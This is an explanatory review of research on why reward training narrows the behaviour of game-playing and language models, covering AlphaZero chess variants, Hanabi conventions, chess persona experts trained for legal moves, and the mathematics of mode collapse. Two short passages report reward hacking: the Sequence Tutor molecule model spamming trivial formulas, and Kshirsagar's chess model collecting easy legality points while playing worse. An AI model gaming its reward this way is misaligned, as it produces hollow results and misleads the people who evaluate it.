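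Forbidding castling slightly reduces the variety of AlphaZero's play overall but increases it after 1. e4. In classical chess, AlphaZero favours the main line of the Berlin defence, which depends on castling. Without castling, the network spreads its choices over more defences. One strong line can therefore make play in an opening considerably less varied, even when the rules allow many alternatives.

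Across the nine variants in the study, those with more variety in the opening tended to produce more draws. The variant with the most variety, in which pawns can never advance two squares at once, had about 7 effective moves per ply and was among the most drawn. This would make sense if more moves lead to the same result when a game is harder to win. But the variant in which stalemate wins had fewer draws than classical chess and slightly more variety in its openings.

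These figures describe one trained network for each set of rules, and that network may leave out good moves that a network from another training run would choose. Four moves per ply therefore estimates how many moves this AlphaZero network considers, not how many are equally good.

### Games in which no style is best

In rock-paper-scissors, every choice beats one alternative and loses to another. Zhang and colleagues call a game non-transitive if it contains strategies A, B and C such that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. An agent that learns only to beat its latest opponent in such a game can cycle, for example from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

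The stable solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option at random a third of the time. An outcome reward can thus give agents identical policies while keeping each agent unpredictable, with 1.58 bits of entropy per move. But the reward only weakly keeps agents at this equilibrium. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, an agent that always plays rock earns the same on average, and it loses more often only once the opponent notices and switches to paper.

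Chess doesn't require this kind of mixing. Both players see the whole board and take turns, so each has a fixed strategy that guarantees at least the result of perfect play. Cycles can occur only among players who sometimes make mistakes. For example, a player who opens sharply might beat one who defends badly, who beats a cautious player, who in turn beats the sharp one.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that if the strategies in a game are arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and the width at each level shows how many form rock-paper-scissors cycles, most games people enjoy are narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top. In this hypothesis, players of middling skill have many styles that beat one another, while at the highest level strength decides most games. If so, winning would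 leave less and less room for distinctive styles as agents improve, which may also be a reason why elite players are difficult to identify from their moves.

The researchers prove that the middle is wide. Their argument uses strategies that spell out an identifying number in their opening moves. Once each player has read the other's number, both follow a prearranged table of who should win. As long as either result is still possible after this exchange, the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. In Go, players can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way, which allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use such strategies, and the proof does not show whether the top is narrow.

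Czarnecki and colleagues used samples for that. They created about 1,000 agents for each of several small games by varying how far standard search programs looked ahead and which random seeds they used. They also included agents that tried to lose. They played the agents against one another and calculated an equilibrium mixture for the whole group. The agents in that mixture formed the strongest cluster. The researchers then removed that cluster and repeated the calculation on the remaining agents until none were left. They used the size of each cluster as the width at that level. The sampled games showed the expected shape, as did agents from the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

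This supports the hypothesis for the sampled agents, but the samples are tiny. Noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ behaviourally different strategies, and Go was sampled only on a 3×3 board. Some games also clearly break the pattern. In Blotto, in which players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as play improves, because a predictable player is easy to beat.

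The main test for chess uses human games. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on more than a billion online games and found the most cycles at ratings of 1300 to 1700, with fewer above and below. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from more than 10,000 games. But both studies grouped players by rating. In the chess study, a "strategy" is the average result of everyone in a rating band, so an attacker and a defender with the same rating count as the same strategy. Where two bands had no games against each other, the study used the result that their ratings predicted. Results predicted from ratings alone can never form a cycle, and these gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players. The method may therefore explain part of the drop in cycles at those ratings.

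Even if the top were truly narrow, the strongest agents could still play differently, because the spinning top only describes who beats whom. For example, two perfect noughts-and-crosses players draw every game and form no cycle, but they can be told apart by their first move if one opens in the corner and the other in the centre.

### Private conventions between partners

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect strategies learned in separate training runs still guarantee their full value against each other. In chess, for example, two players with different but equally sound openings can play each other without difficulty. Cooperative games lack this property, so an arbitrary choice made in training can be disastrous with a new partner.

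Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a simple example. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. An agent trained with a copy of itself learns to pull one particular lever and always scores 1 with that copy. Two agents from separate runs match only one time in ten, because the reward is the same for all ten levers and each run can settle on a different one.

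The problem is much larger in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give limited hints about colour or number, which partners use to play cards in the right order for a maximum score of 25. A pair can do well by giving hints secret meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example that "blue" might mean "play your first card from the left". Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

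Their remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training. A convention that depends on a particular colour then fails in training too, so agents have to play in ways that work however a partner labels the colours. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and compared how the agents scored when paired with their own training partners and when paired with the other agents.

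| Training method | With own partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task trained agents to predict whether a card was playable or could be discarded, which encouraged them to rely on the literal content of hints. Agents trained with any of the four methods score about the same with their own partners, so the reward doesn't show how differently they play. The 12 agents also differed in network design as well as random seed, so the seeds alone don't account for the whole drop to 2.52. An earlier self-play agent, chosen because it cooperated unusually well, still scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their seeds.

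People also had trouble with private conventions. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with that earlier self-play agent and one with the best Other-Play agent. They averaged 9.15 points with the first and 15.75 with the second.

Conventions can be arbitrary and still help the partners who share them. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes agents that don't rely on conventions at their first level of training. In three-player Hanabi, they scored 20.52 with their own partners and 20.41 with separately trained ones. Other-Play agents, which do use conventions, scored about three points higher with their own partners (23.98) and about three points lower with separately trained ones (17.36).

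Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but also cooperate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) covers the version without messages between players. It describes DORA, an earlier self-play agent trained without any human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full seven-player game it played poorly with any agents other than copies of itself.

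One way to avoid this is to anchor training to human play. Researchers first train a policy to imitate human players, then penalise the agent for departing from it, measuring the difference by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Earlier Diplomacy research applied such a penalty to a method for finding equilibria. The resulting agents predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. When several strategies would win equally often, the outcome reward doesn't distinguish between them, but the penalty is smallest for the one closest to human play.

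## What happened when chess models were rewarded only for legal moves?

The models broke the rules less often, but they also drew more games, and most of them won slightly fewer. Frisoni and colleagues, who ran this experiment on their ten persona experts, argue from the design of the reward that it preserves style, but they did not check whether each expert still played like its grandmaster afterwards. Their game results give some reason to doubt that the reward did not change the experts' choices among legal moves.

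### How the experts learned to avoid illegal moves

Each persona expert is a network of about 50 million parameters, tiny compared with current language models. The ten experts, all copies of one general chess model, imitate Viswanathan Anand, Levon Aronian, Magnus Carlsen, Fabiano Caruana, Alireza Firouzja, Anish Giri, Hikaru Nakamura, Ian Nepomniachtchi, Wesley So and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player's collection ranged in size from 1,220 games for Vachier-Lagrave to 13,238 for Nepomniachtchi.

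These models have no built-in board, so they have to infer which moves are legal from the written record of the game. A model can reach 99.8% legal moves, but at that rate about 8% of games would contain an illegal move within the model's first 40 moves. Frisoni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one player's games makes the problem worse, because the fine-tuned model loses some of what the general model had learned.

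The researchers trained the experts for legality with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt. For each position, the expert samples eight moves. The verifier gives 1 for a legal move, −1 for text that is not chess notation, and 0.5 − d for a well-formed illegal move, where d is the edit distance to the nearest legal move, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the expert writes Nf6 and the nearest legal move is Ne6, one of the three characters is wrong, so d is 1/3 and the score is about 0.17.

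GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five of the eight candidates are legal, two have one wrong character out of three, and one is nonsense. Each legal move gets +0.67, each move with one wrong character gets −0.55, and the nonsense gets −2.26. Training makes the candidates with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all eight candidates are legal, they all get zero.

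The 6,000 training steps covered 384,000 candidate moves per expert and took a little under an hour on one graphics card. Every expert's average score rose. The averages started between −0.60 (Anand) and −0.28 (Caruana) and ended between 0.01 (Firouzja) and 0.50 (Nakamura).

These final scores are surprisingly low. Since no candidate can score below −1, an average of 0.50 means at most 75% of the Nakamura expert's candidates were legal, and for the Firouzja expert the limit was about 50%. Yet both experts won about half of their test games, in which a single illegal move loses, so nearly all their moves in those games must have been legal. The difference is probably because the experts sampled their training candidates at random but played their most probable move in test games. Much of the reward training therefore acted on moves that the experts would rarely play in a match.

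The training objective also penalises changes to the policy. As Frisoni and colleagues write it, the penalty measures change from the expert's policy before the latest update, not from the persona as it stood after imitation. Because that reference point moves with the expert, the penalty can slow the drift but does not limit how far the expert moves over 6,000 steps. A fixed reference model would restrain the drift more firmly, although Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the usual way of adding such a penalty in GRPO gives biased gradients and so does not optimise the intended objective.

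### More draws and fewer wins

Frisoni and colleagues had each expert play ten sets of 100 games against a weak setting of Stockfish, before and after the legality training. They measured legality as the percentage of games that did not end with an illegal move by the expert. Legality rose for nine of the ten experts.

The table gives the results of the games in per cent. The score counts a win as one point and a draw as half.

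| Expert | Draws before | Draws after | Wins before | Wins after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | 14.7 | 15.8 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Aronian | 14.6 | 20.5 | 52.6 | 47.3 | 59.9 | 57.6 |
| Carlsen | 15.2 | 23.3 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| Caruana | 14.4 | 20.4 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Firouzja | 15.8 | 18.7 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| Giri | 16.2 | 19.4 | 55.6 | 54.1 | 63.7 | 63.8 |
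| Nakamura | 16.1 | 20.9 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| Nepomniachtchi | 13.5 | 19.4 | 58.5 | 53.2 | 65.3 | 62.9 |
| So | 18.5 | 22.6 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Vachier-Lagrave | 16.3 | 17.1 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 57.8 | 58.4 |

Draws rose for all ten experts, by between 0.8 and 8.1 percentage points. The paper's text gives the range as 3 to 8 points, which leaves out the small increases for Anand and Vachier-Lagrave. Wins fell for eight experts, with the largest drop for Caruana. On average, draws rose by 4.3 points, wins fell by 2.8 and losses fell by 1.5, so the average score hardly changed. With 1,000 games before training and 1,000 after, the standard error of a change in one expert's draw rate is about 1.7 points. Chance could easily explain the two smallest increases, but not the average increase.

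Frisoni and colleagues interpret the extra draws as a shift towards caution, with fewer risky moves. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, they use these results to answer how the training affects playing style. In a later version, they discuss the same figures in terms of playing strength. They also name different opponents, Stockfish level 1 (roughly 1,470 Elo) in the first version and level 0 (roughly 1,320 Elo) in the later one. This discrepancy matters little for comparing play before and after training, provided that the opponent was the same both times.

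The February version attributes the gain in legality to the experts' deeper understanding of positions and their strategic implications. The nearly unchanged scores don't support that, and the later version claims only that the experts follow the rules better. It also describes the reward experiments as deliberately narrow, because they train single moves rather than whole games.

### Are more draws a change of style?

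The draw rate alone doesn't show whether the models' style changed, because weak play and cautious play can both produce more draws. According to the February version, the experts played the middlegame more accurately after the legality training but often failed to deliver the final checkmate, and so drew games they were winning. Before the training, they had taken more risks. Failing to finish a won game is a weakness, whereas preferring a quiet line to an equally sound sharp one is a matter of style. Counting how many draws came from positions that Stockfish judged to be winning would help to separate the two.

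The legality reward gives an expert no reason to finish a game, since it earns 1 for every move even if it only shuffles its king back and forth. An agent trained on wins may delay winning, as the Go and chess agents that played slack moves did, but it loses reward if it never wins. The imitation data did include endings, because Frisoni and colleagues had used Stockfish to extend games that stopped before a forced mate. The legality training may have weakened the habit of finishing games, since it rewarded the mating move no more than any other legal move.

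Even if the experts did become more cautious, they may not have become more alike, since they could all have shifted by the same amount. Their draw rates ranged from 13.5% to 18.5% before the training and from 15.8% to 23.3% after it, so by this measure they moved slightly further apart. But draw rate is a crude measure of style, because experts with quite different styles can draw equally often, and a gap in draw rates may reflect only a difference in strength.

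### What the researchers did not measure

Frisoni and colleagues measured how often an expert predicts its grandmaster's moves, which is a simple test of persona, but they did not report this figure after the legality training. The later version of the paper also leaves the reward-trained experts out of its other style tests. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether the experts kept or lost their grandmasters' preferences.

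Frisoni and colleagues suggest that experts with moderate final training scores, such as Caruana and Carlsen, better balance legality with faithfulness to their grandmasters. This suggests that legality and style may compete, since there would be no trade-off if the reward did not affect choices among legal moves. They do not measure the trade-off, so it is a conjecture, but it fits poorly with their argument that the legality reward keeps rules and style separate.

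The researchers did not test rewarding game results either. The February version mentions preliminary experiments with a reward based on how much each move changed Stockfish's evaluation. This reward barely improved accuracy or legality, and they dropped it. They do not report its effect on style. Since it hardly changed the experts' accuracy, it may not have changed their style much either, but that would show only that this training was weak.

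### Removing illegal moves during play

Constrained decoding makes a model follow the rules without any reward training. Before each move, a program removes the illegal options and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If p(m) is the model's original probability for a legal move m, its new probability is

q(m) = p(m) / Σ p(m′),

where the sum runs over all legal moves m′. Suppose an expert gives 30% to Nf3, 20% to d4 and 50% to illegal moves. Constrained decoding raises Nf3 to 60% and d4 to 40%, so the expert still prefers Nf3 by three to two. The same holds for any two legal moves, because the program divides both probabilities by the same number. The network itself doesn't change at all.

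This guarantee holds only if the program works with complete moves. The persona experts write moves one character at a time, and removing illegal characters one by one can change the relative probabilities of the legal moves. Suppose an expert starts its move with N 60% of the time and writes d4 the other 40%. Two thirds of the knight moves it writes are illegal, and the rest are Nf3. As complete moves, d4 has a probability of 40% and Nf3 only 20%, so correct rescaling gives d4 two thirds and Nf3 one third. A program that checks each character separately allows the N, since a legal move begins with it, and then allows only f3 to follow. The expert then plays Nf3 60% of the time, which makes it more likely than d4.

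Checking a model's text piece by piece to allow only valid outputs can distort their probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that considers 17 valid strings equally likely. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but checking piece by piece makes some more likely than others. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that, to avoid this in general, the program must weight each possible next piece of text by the model's probability of eventually completing a valid output from there. A typical chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, so a program can avoid the problem by calculating the probability of each complete move.

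Frisoni and colleagues compared constrained decoding with the legality reward for the five experts they judged best. The figures are scores against the same weak Stockfish.

| Expert | Imitation only | With constrained decoding | With legality reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen | 62.6 | 76.4 | 62.8 | 77.1 |
| Giri | 63.7 | 79.0 | 63.8 | 79.7 |
| Nakamura | 63.5 | 77.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
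| Nepomniachtchi | 65.3 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 75.9 |
| So | 65.6 | 76.4 | 64.0 | 76.8 |
| Average | 64.1 | 77.1 | 63.6 | 77.5 |

Constrained decoding raised the scores by 11 to 15 points, while the legality reward lowered the average by half a point. (The appendix's text gives gains of 7.3 to 11.2 points for constrained decoding, which doesn't match its table.) Adding the reward to constrained decoding raised the average by another 0.4 points, which is well within the range of chance. Constrained decoding is the better choice here for anyone who mainly wants legal moves and stronger play, and if it is applied to complete moves, it also preserves the persona's preferences exactly.

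Constrained decoding also led to more wins and fewer draws, whereas the reward did the opposite. If the reward had only prevented illegal moves, the win rate should have risen, because the experts would have won some of the games they used to forfeit and still won the games they won before. The fall in the win rate suggests that the legality training also changed which legal moves the experts played.

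This inference has a weak point because, by the same reasoning, constrained decoding should not have reduced draws, yet it did. Preventing forfeits can't turn a draw into a win, so something else must have changed in those games, perhaps because of how the program restricted which characters the experts could output. A better test would apply constrained decoding, with complete moves, to each expert before and after its legality training and compare its move probabilities in the same positions. Any difference would come from the reward. Frisoni and colleagues had both sets of models but compared only their scores.

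### Rules of melody

An earlier music experiment did test how training on rules changes a model's learned habits. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) first trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The network learned to repeat notes too often, so they added rewards based on a composition textbook. A melody received a higher reward if it stayed in key, began on the key's main note, repeated short musical ideas and followed large leaps in the traditional way.

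The researchers did not want the network to forget the songs, so they kept a fixed copy of it and penalised the trained model for moving away. The training maximised

E[r] / c − KL(q ‖ p),

where r is the reward for following the rules, q is the trained model's distribution over melodies, p is the fixed copy's distribution, and c sets how strongly the copy holds the model back. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, like the one that anchored the Diplomacy agents to human play.

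Training with this penalty corrected most of the targeted faults. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and the share belonging to a recognisable musical idea rose from 6% to about 70% or more. In comparisons by online raters, melodies from all three versions of the method did better than the original network's.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the rules without the penalty. It began with the same learned weights, but the fixed copy came to give its notes an average probability of only about 2.6%, which is what picking at random from the model's 38 possible actions would produce. They therefore describe the result as "essentially a random policy" relative to what the network had learned from the songs. The notes need not have been random in themselves, since the model was still learning the rules. But starting with learned habits was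 not enough to preserve them, whereas the models trained with the penalty stayed closer to the fixed copy even after three million training steps.

The persona experts had no comparable anchor, so this result is a reason not to assume that their habits would survive any amount of legality training. It does not show that the habits disappeared, because the training differed. The music rules rewarded many features of a melody by different amounts, from a penalty of 100 for repeating a note too often to a bonus of 3 for a single highest or lowest note, while the chess reward treats all legal moves alike. The music models also used a form of Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and chooses actions from those values. Without the anchoring penalty, those values are not based on the songs. GRPO, which trained the chess experts for only 6,000 steps, instead adjusts the probabilities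 that a model already has.

A second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* suggests how a validity reward could make a model cautious. The network wrote chemical formulas as text, and only 30% of them described valid molecules. Jaques and colleagues rewarded validity together with several properties useful in a drug. The model first exploited the reward by writing a single N over and over, or long chains of carbon atoms. Extra penalties curbed this, and validity rose to 36%, but the molecules remained simpler than before. The researchers attribute this partly to simple formulas being more likely to be valid, though some of the rewarded properties also favoured simplicity.

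Something similar could happen in chess. When an expert has an uncertain estimate of the position, moving the queen across the board risks being illegal because another piece may block the way. A short king move may be more likely to be legal. GRPO gives every character of a move the same credit or blame, so an illegal queen move also makes the opening letter Q less likely in that position, and with it every legal queen move. The expert might learn to move its queen less, even though legal queen and king moves earn the same reward. This would look like caution, but nobody has checked whether the experts' choice of pieces changed this way.

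### Other chess models with legality rewards

No published study appears to have compared a chess model's style before and after training on a legality-only reward. Most related work rewards good moves as well as legal ones. *ChessArena* (2025) adds up points for the correct format, a legal move and one of Stockfish's top moves. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) rewards either the best move or the estimated chance of winning after a move, along with terms for format and language. Any change in style after such training could come from the reward for good moves.

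Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, give a language model a list of allowed moves in the prompt, penalise any other output by a fixed amount and use a chess engine to score the allowed moves. Their formula connects this reward approach with constrained decoding, because if the penalty grows without limit, the best policy never chooses a move outside the list. Which allowed move the model should prefer depends on the engine's scores, not on the penalty.

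They also had to make the model try more moves. In GRPO, a model can keep proposing the same few likely moves, which leaves the method little to compare. Their program therefore removes moves the model has already tried from the list and prompts it again, until the model finds the engine's best move or runs out of attempts. This makes the model explore more widely during training, but the aim is to find the best move. They judged the result by puzzles and by how much value the model's moves lost in full games, neither of which measures style.

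*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a legality reward affects which legal moves a model chooses. Kshirsagar trained a much larger language model, with 14 billion parameters, to choose and explain chess moves. In an early design, the reward added points for legality to points for move quality. The model learned to collect the easy legality points, and its moves became worse than they had been before reward training.

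Kshirsagar then made legality a condition for earning any reward. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate scored −1, while most legal moves scored exp(−L/120), where L is the loss compared with Stockfish's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. A move 1.2 pawns worse than Stockfish's best scored about 0.37. In the version of the model that does part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, training with this reward raised legal moves from 48% to 61%. Agreement with Stockfish's top choice stayed about the same, even though the reward favoured better moves.

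The early design's failure shows that a model can get worse at choosing moves while it learns to earn points for legality. That reward also included a term for quality, so the result does not carry over directly to the persona experts. Still, the result suggests it is risky to assume, without measuring, that a model's choices among legal moves stay the same while it learns the rules.

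## Why can a reward that treats all valid answers alike still narrow behaviour?

Dymetman points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that when a reward scores all valid answers equally, infinitely many policies earn the maximum. Which one a model learns depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the rule that updates the network, and which answers the model happens to sample. In theory, the penalty exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid answers. In most experiments, though, models produce fewer kinds of correct answer after this training than before.

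### The policy that keeps every preference

Suppose a chess expert plays move A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30 and C with 0.10, and writes illegal moves the remaining 0.10 of the time. A legal move earns 1 and an illegal move earns 0. With a KL penalty like the one that anchored the melody models, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

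π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman proves this by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well.

With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of every legal move by e², or about 7.39, leaves the probability of illegal moves unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1.

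| Move | Reference model | After multiplying | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 3.695 | 0.547 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.217 | 0.328 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.739 | 0.109 |
| Illegal | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.015 |

The legal moves are still in the ratio 5:3:1. This holds for any positive β, because the formula multiplies the probability of every legal move by the same number. β only affects how many illegal moves remain. To reduce them to 0.1%, for example, β would have to be about 0.21.

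As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the distribution that constrained decoding over whole moves produces. A perfectly optimised legality reward with a fixed reference model would therefore do what Frisoni and colleagues hoped. Their experts had no fixed reference model, so the formula does not apply to them.

### How the favourite gains

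Even if the best policy keeps the ratios, training may not get there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the simplest case, in which a model has one choice to make and gives each option i a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by setting pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ). Plain gradient ascent then changes the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which works out as

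dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ aᵢ,

where t is training time and aᵢ is the option's reward minus the current average reward. The factor pᵢ is there because the model samples option i with probability pᵢ, so training reinforces common options more often than rare ones. Subtracting the equations for two options gives

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

If the model writes illegal moves with probability u, its average reward is 1 − u, so for two legal moves i and j, aᵢ and aⱼ both equal u. The right-hand side then becomes u(pᵢ − pⱼ). This is positive whenever move i is the more likely of the two, so its lead over move j keeps growing as long as the model still writes some illegal moves, even though both moves always earn the same reward.

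The example above has an exact solution. Each move has a weight wᵢ = exp(zᵢ), which starts at the move's initial probability. During training, 1/wᵢ falls by the same amount τ for every legal move, so the weights of A, B and C are 1/(2 − τ), 1/(3.33 − τ) and 1/(10 − τ). A's weight grows fastest because its denominator is closest to zero. The product of all four weights stays constant, which determines the weight of the illegal moves. The table shows each legal move's share of the legal total as the errors disappear.

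| Illegal probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 59.4% | 31.3% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 69.5% | 24.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 84.3% | 13.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 93.8% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

When illegal moves have fallen to 0.1%, A has risen from 56% to 84% of legal play. With the same error rate, the best policy under a KL penalty would have kept A at 56%. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, but in this simple case that changes only the speed of training, because it multiplies every aᵢ by the same number.

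The legal moves stay in the same order of probability, since each becomes more probable relative to every less likely one. An agent that always plays its most probable legal move would therefore play exactly as before, and the narrowing would show only when it samples. The chess experts played their most probable moves in test games, so if their choices among legal moves did change, as the fall in their wins suggests, this mechanism alone cannot be the reason. Something else must have contributed, such as chance in sampling or the effect of training in one position on play in another.

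### Does the algorithm matter?

Sinha and colleagues go further and say that training to maximise expected reward inevitably causes collapse, "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm". But their proof covers only plain gradient ascent on softmax scores, and another standard algorithm gives a different result.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, while plain gradient ascent measures it by how much the scores change. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compares simplified versions of the two update rules. The plain rule changes each score in proportion to pᵢ aᵢ, and the natural rule changes it in proportion to aᵢ alone. Under the natural rule, the log ratio of two options therefore changes at the rate aᵢ − aⱼ, which is zero for any two legal moves. A natural-gradient learner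 thus removes the errors and keeps the ratio at 5:3:1 throughout training.

After training for a time t, the natural gradient gives probabilities proportional to p₀(a) · exp(t · r(a)), where p₀ is the starting policy. This is exactly the previous formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 1/t. At t = 2 it gives the same probabilities as in the first table (0.547, 0.328, 0.109 and 0.015), although this learner had no KL penalty.

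Both algorithms maximise the same expected reward from the same starting point, but only one narrows, so the objective alone cannot explain the narrowing. Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with the difference in their rewards. That describes the natural gradient, under which equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged, but it does not match their theorem, in which the rewards are multiplied by probabilities.

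If plain gradient ascent maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the only policy with no zero probabilities at which the updates stop is π*, with its ratio of 5:3:1. But the policy can narrow before it gets there. At the start it equals the reference model, so the penalty has no gradient and the favourite answer gains probability just as it would without a penalty. The penalty then grows and pulls the ratios back. With a small β this pull is weak, and a training run that ends early may stop while the policy is still much narrower than π*.

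How developers implement the penalty also affects whether it works. Shah and colleagues examined a common version that adds the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities directly to the training loss. The gradient of this added term is zero on average, so it does not systematically pull the model towards the reference model, however large β is.

Training a real network follows neither simple rule, because the same parameters produce the probabilities in every position and optimisers rescale the steps for individual parameters. So although the calculation proves that narrowing can happen without any difference in reward, it does not predict how much a particular model will narrow.

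Sinha and colleagues' experiments suggest that the feedback is strong in practice. In one, an agent moved across a grid to either of two destinations with equal rewards. Thirty-five routes led to the first and only seven to the second. The agent trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the first almost every time, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. In another, a language model with 4 billion parameters proposed hypotheses to fit some data, and a program rewarded any that fit. After GRPO with a KL penalty, repeated sampling recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 9.5% of the valid logical expressions. Rescaling the reward to favour rarer answers raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. The comparison shows that training with a validity reward need not end in such low coverage. It does not show how much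 coverage GRPO removed, because the researchers do not give results for the model before training.

### Chance can pick a favourite

The equations above assume that training averages over all possible samples, but real training uses a few samples per problem. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows that this alone can make one of two initially equally likely answers more likely than the other.

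The model has 300 possible responses. Twenty represent one correct way of reasoning and twenty represent another, and each group starts with about 48% of the probability. All forty correct responses earn the same reward. With unlimited samples per update, the two groups stay equally likely. With 8, 16 or 32 samples, their probabilities diverge, generally more when there are fewer samples. One group comes up slightly more often by luck, training reinforces it, and it then comes up even more often.

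The researchers next ran 900 trials with KL penalties of 0.01 or 0.05, some of them with groups of unequal size. They counted a way of reasoning as under-sampled once the model would produce it less than once per batch on average, meaning a probability below 12.5% with eight samples or about 3% with thirty-two. This happened within 1,000 updates in 832 of the trials. The under-sampled group rose back above the threshold in the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those 832. Training cannot directly reinforce an answer that the model does not produce, so recovery depends entirely on the small KL penalty.

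This experiment used a table of 300 scores instead of a neural network, so its percentages do not carry over to language models. But it separates two kinds of narrowing that matter for style. The feedback in the exact equations strengthens whatever preference the model started with. Sampling noise can create a preference where there was none, or overturn a slight one, and may do so differently in each run.

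### Disagreement about the cause

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, seem from their title to reject the case for preservation. In fact they start from the same formula for the best policy. For any two answers a and b it gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A small difference in reward can produce a large difference in how often the model gives each answer if β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is small. Suppose a reference model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 1.00 and the other 0.99, perhaps because of a small bonus for tidy formatting. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer about 1.1 times as often as the second. With β = 0.001, the paper's example of a weak penalty, it gives the first about 22,000 times as often. The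 best policy keeps the reference model's ratios between valid answers only if the reward scores those answers exactly alike.

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the best policy gives them in the same ratios as the reference model, which GX-Chen and colleagues also consider a problem. If the reference model gives one correct answer 500 times as often as another, so does the best policy, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. They call the objective "designed to mode collapse" because its best policy often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. With equal rewards, the reference model was already that narrow, and the reward did not make it narrower. The disagreement with Frisoni and colleagues is mostly about aims, since keeping the ratios is a failure if the goal is for a model to offer every good answer, but a success if the goal is to preserve a persona.

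Other researchers blame the penalty's form. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the version used in standard training, reverse KL, is often called "mode-seeking" because it is thought to settle on one peak of a distribution that has several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to this tendency, which it says reinforces the first successful answer found. *The Choice of Divergence* also describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and proposes alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition does not transfer well to reinforcement learning, where the rewards, the reference model and β together determine the best policy. The chess example supports their view, because its penalty is a reverse KL and the best policy keeps all three legal moves.

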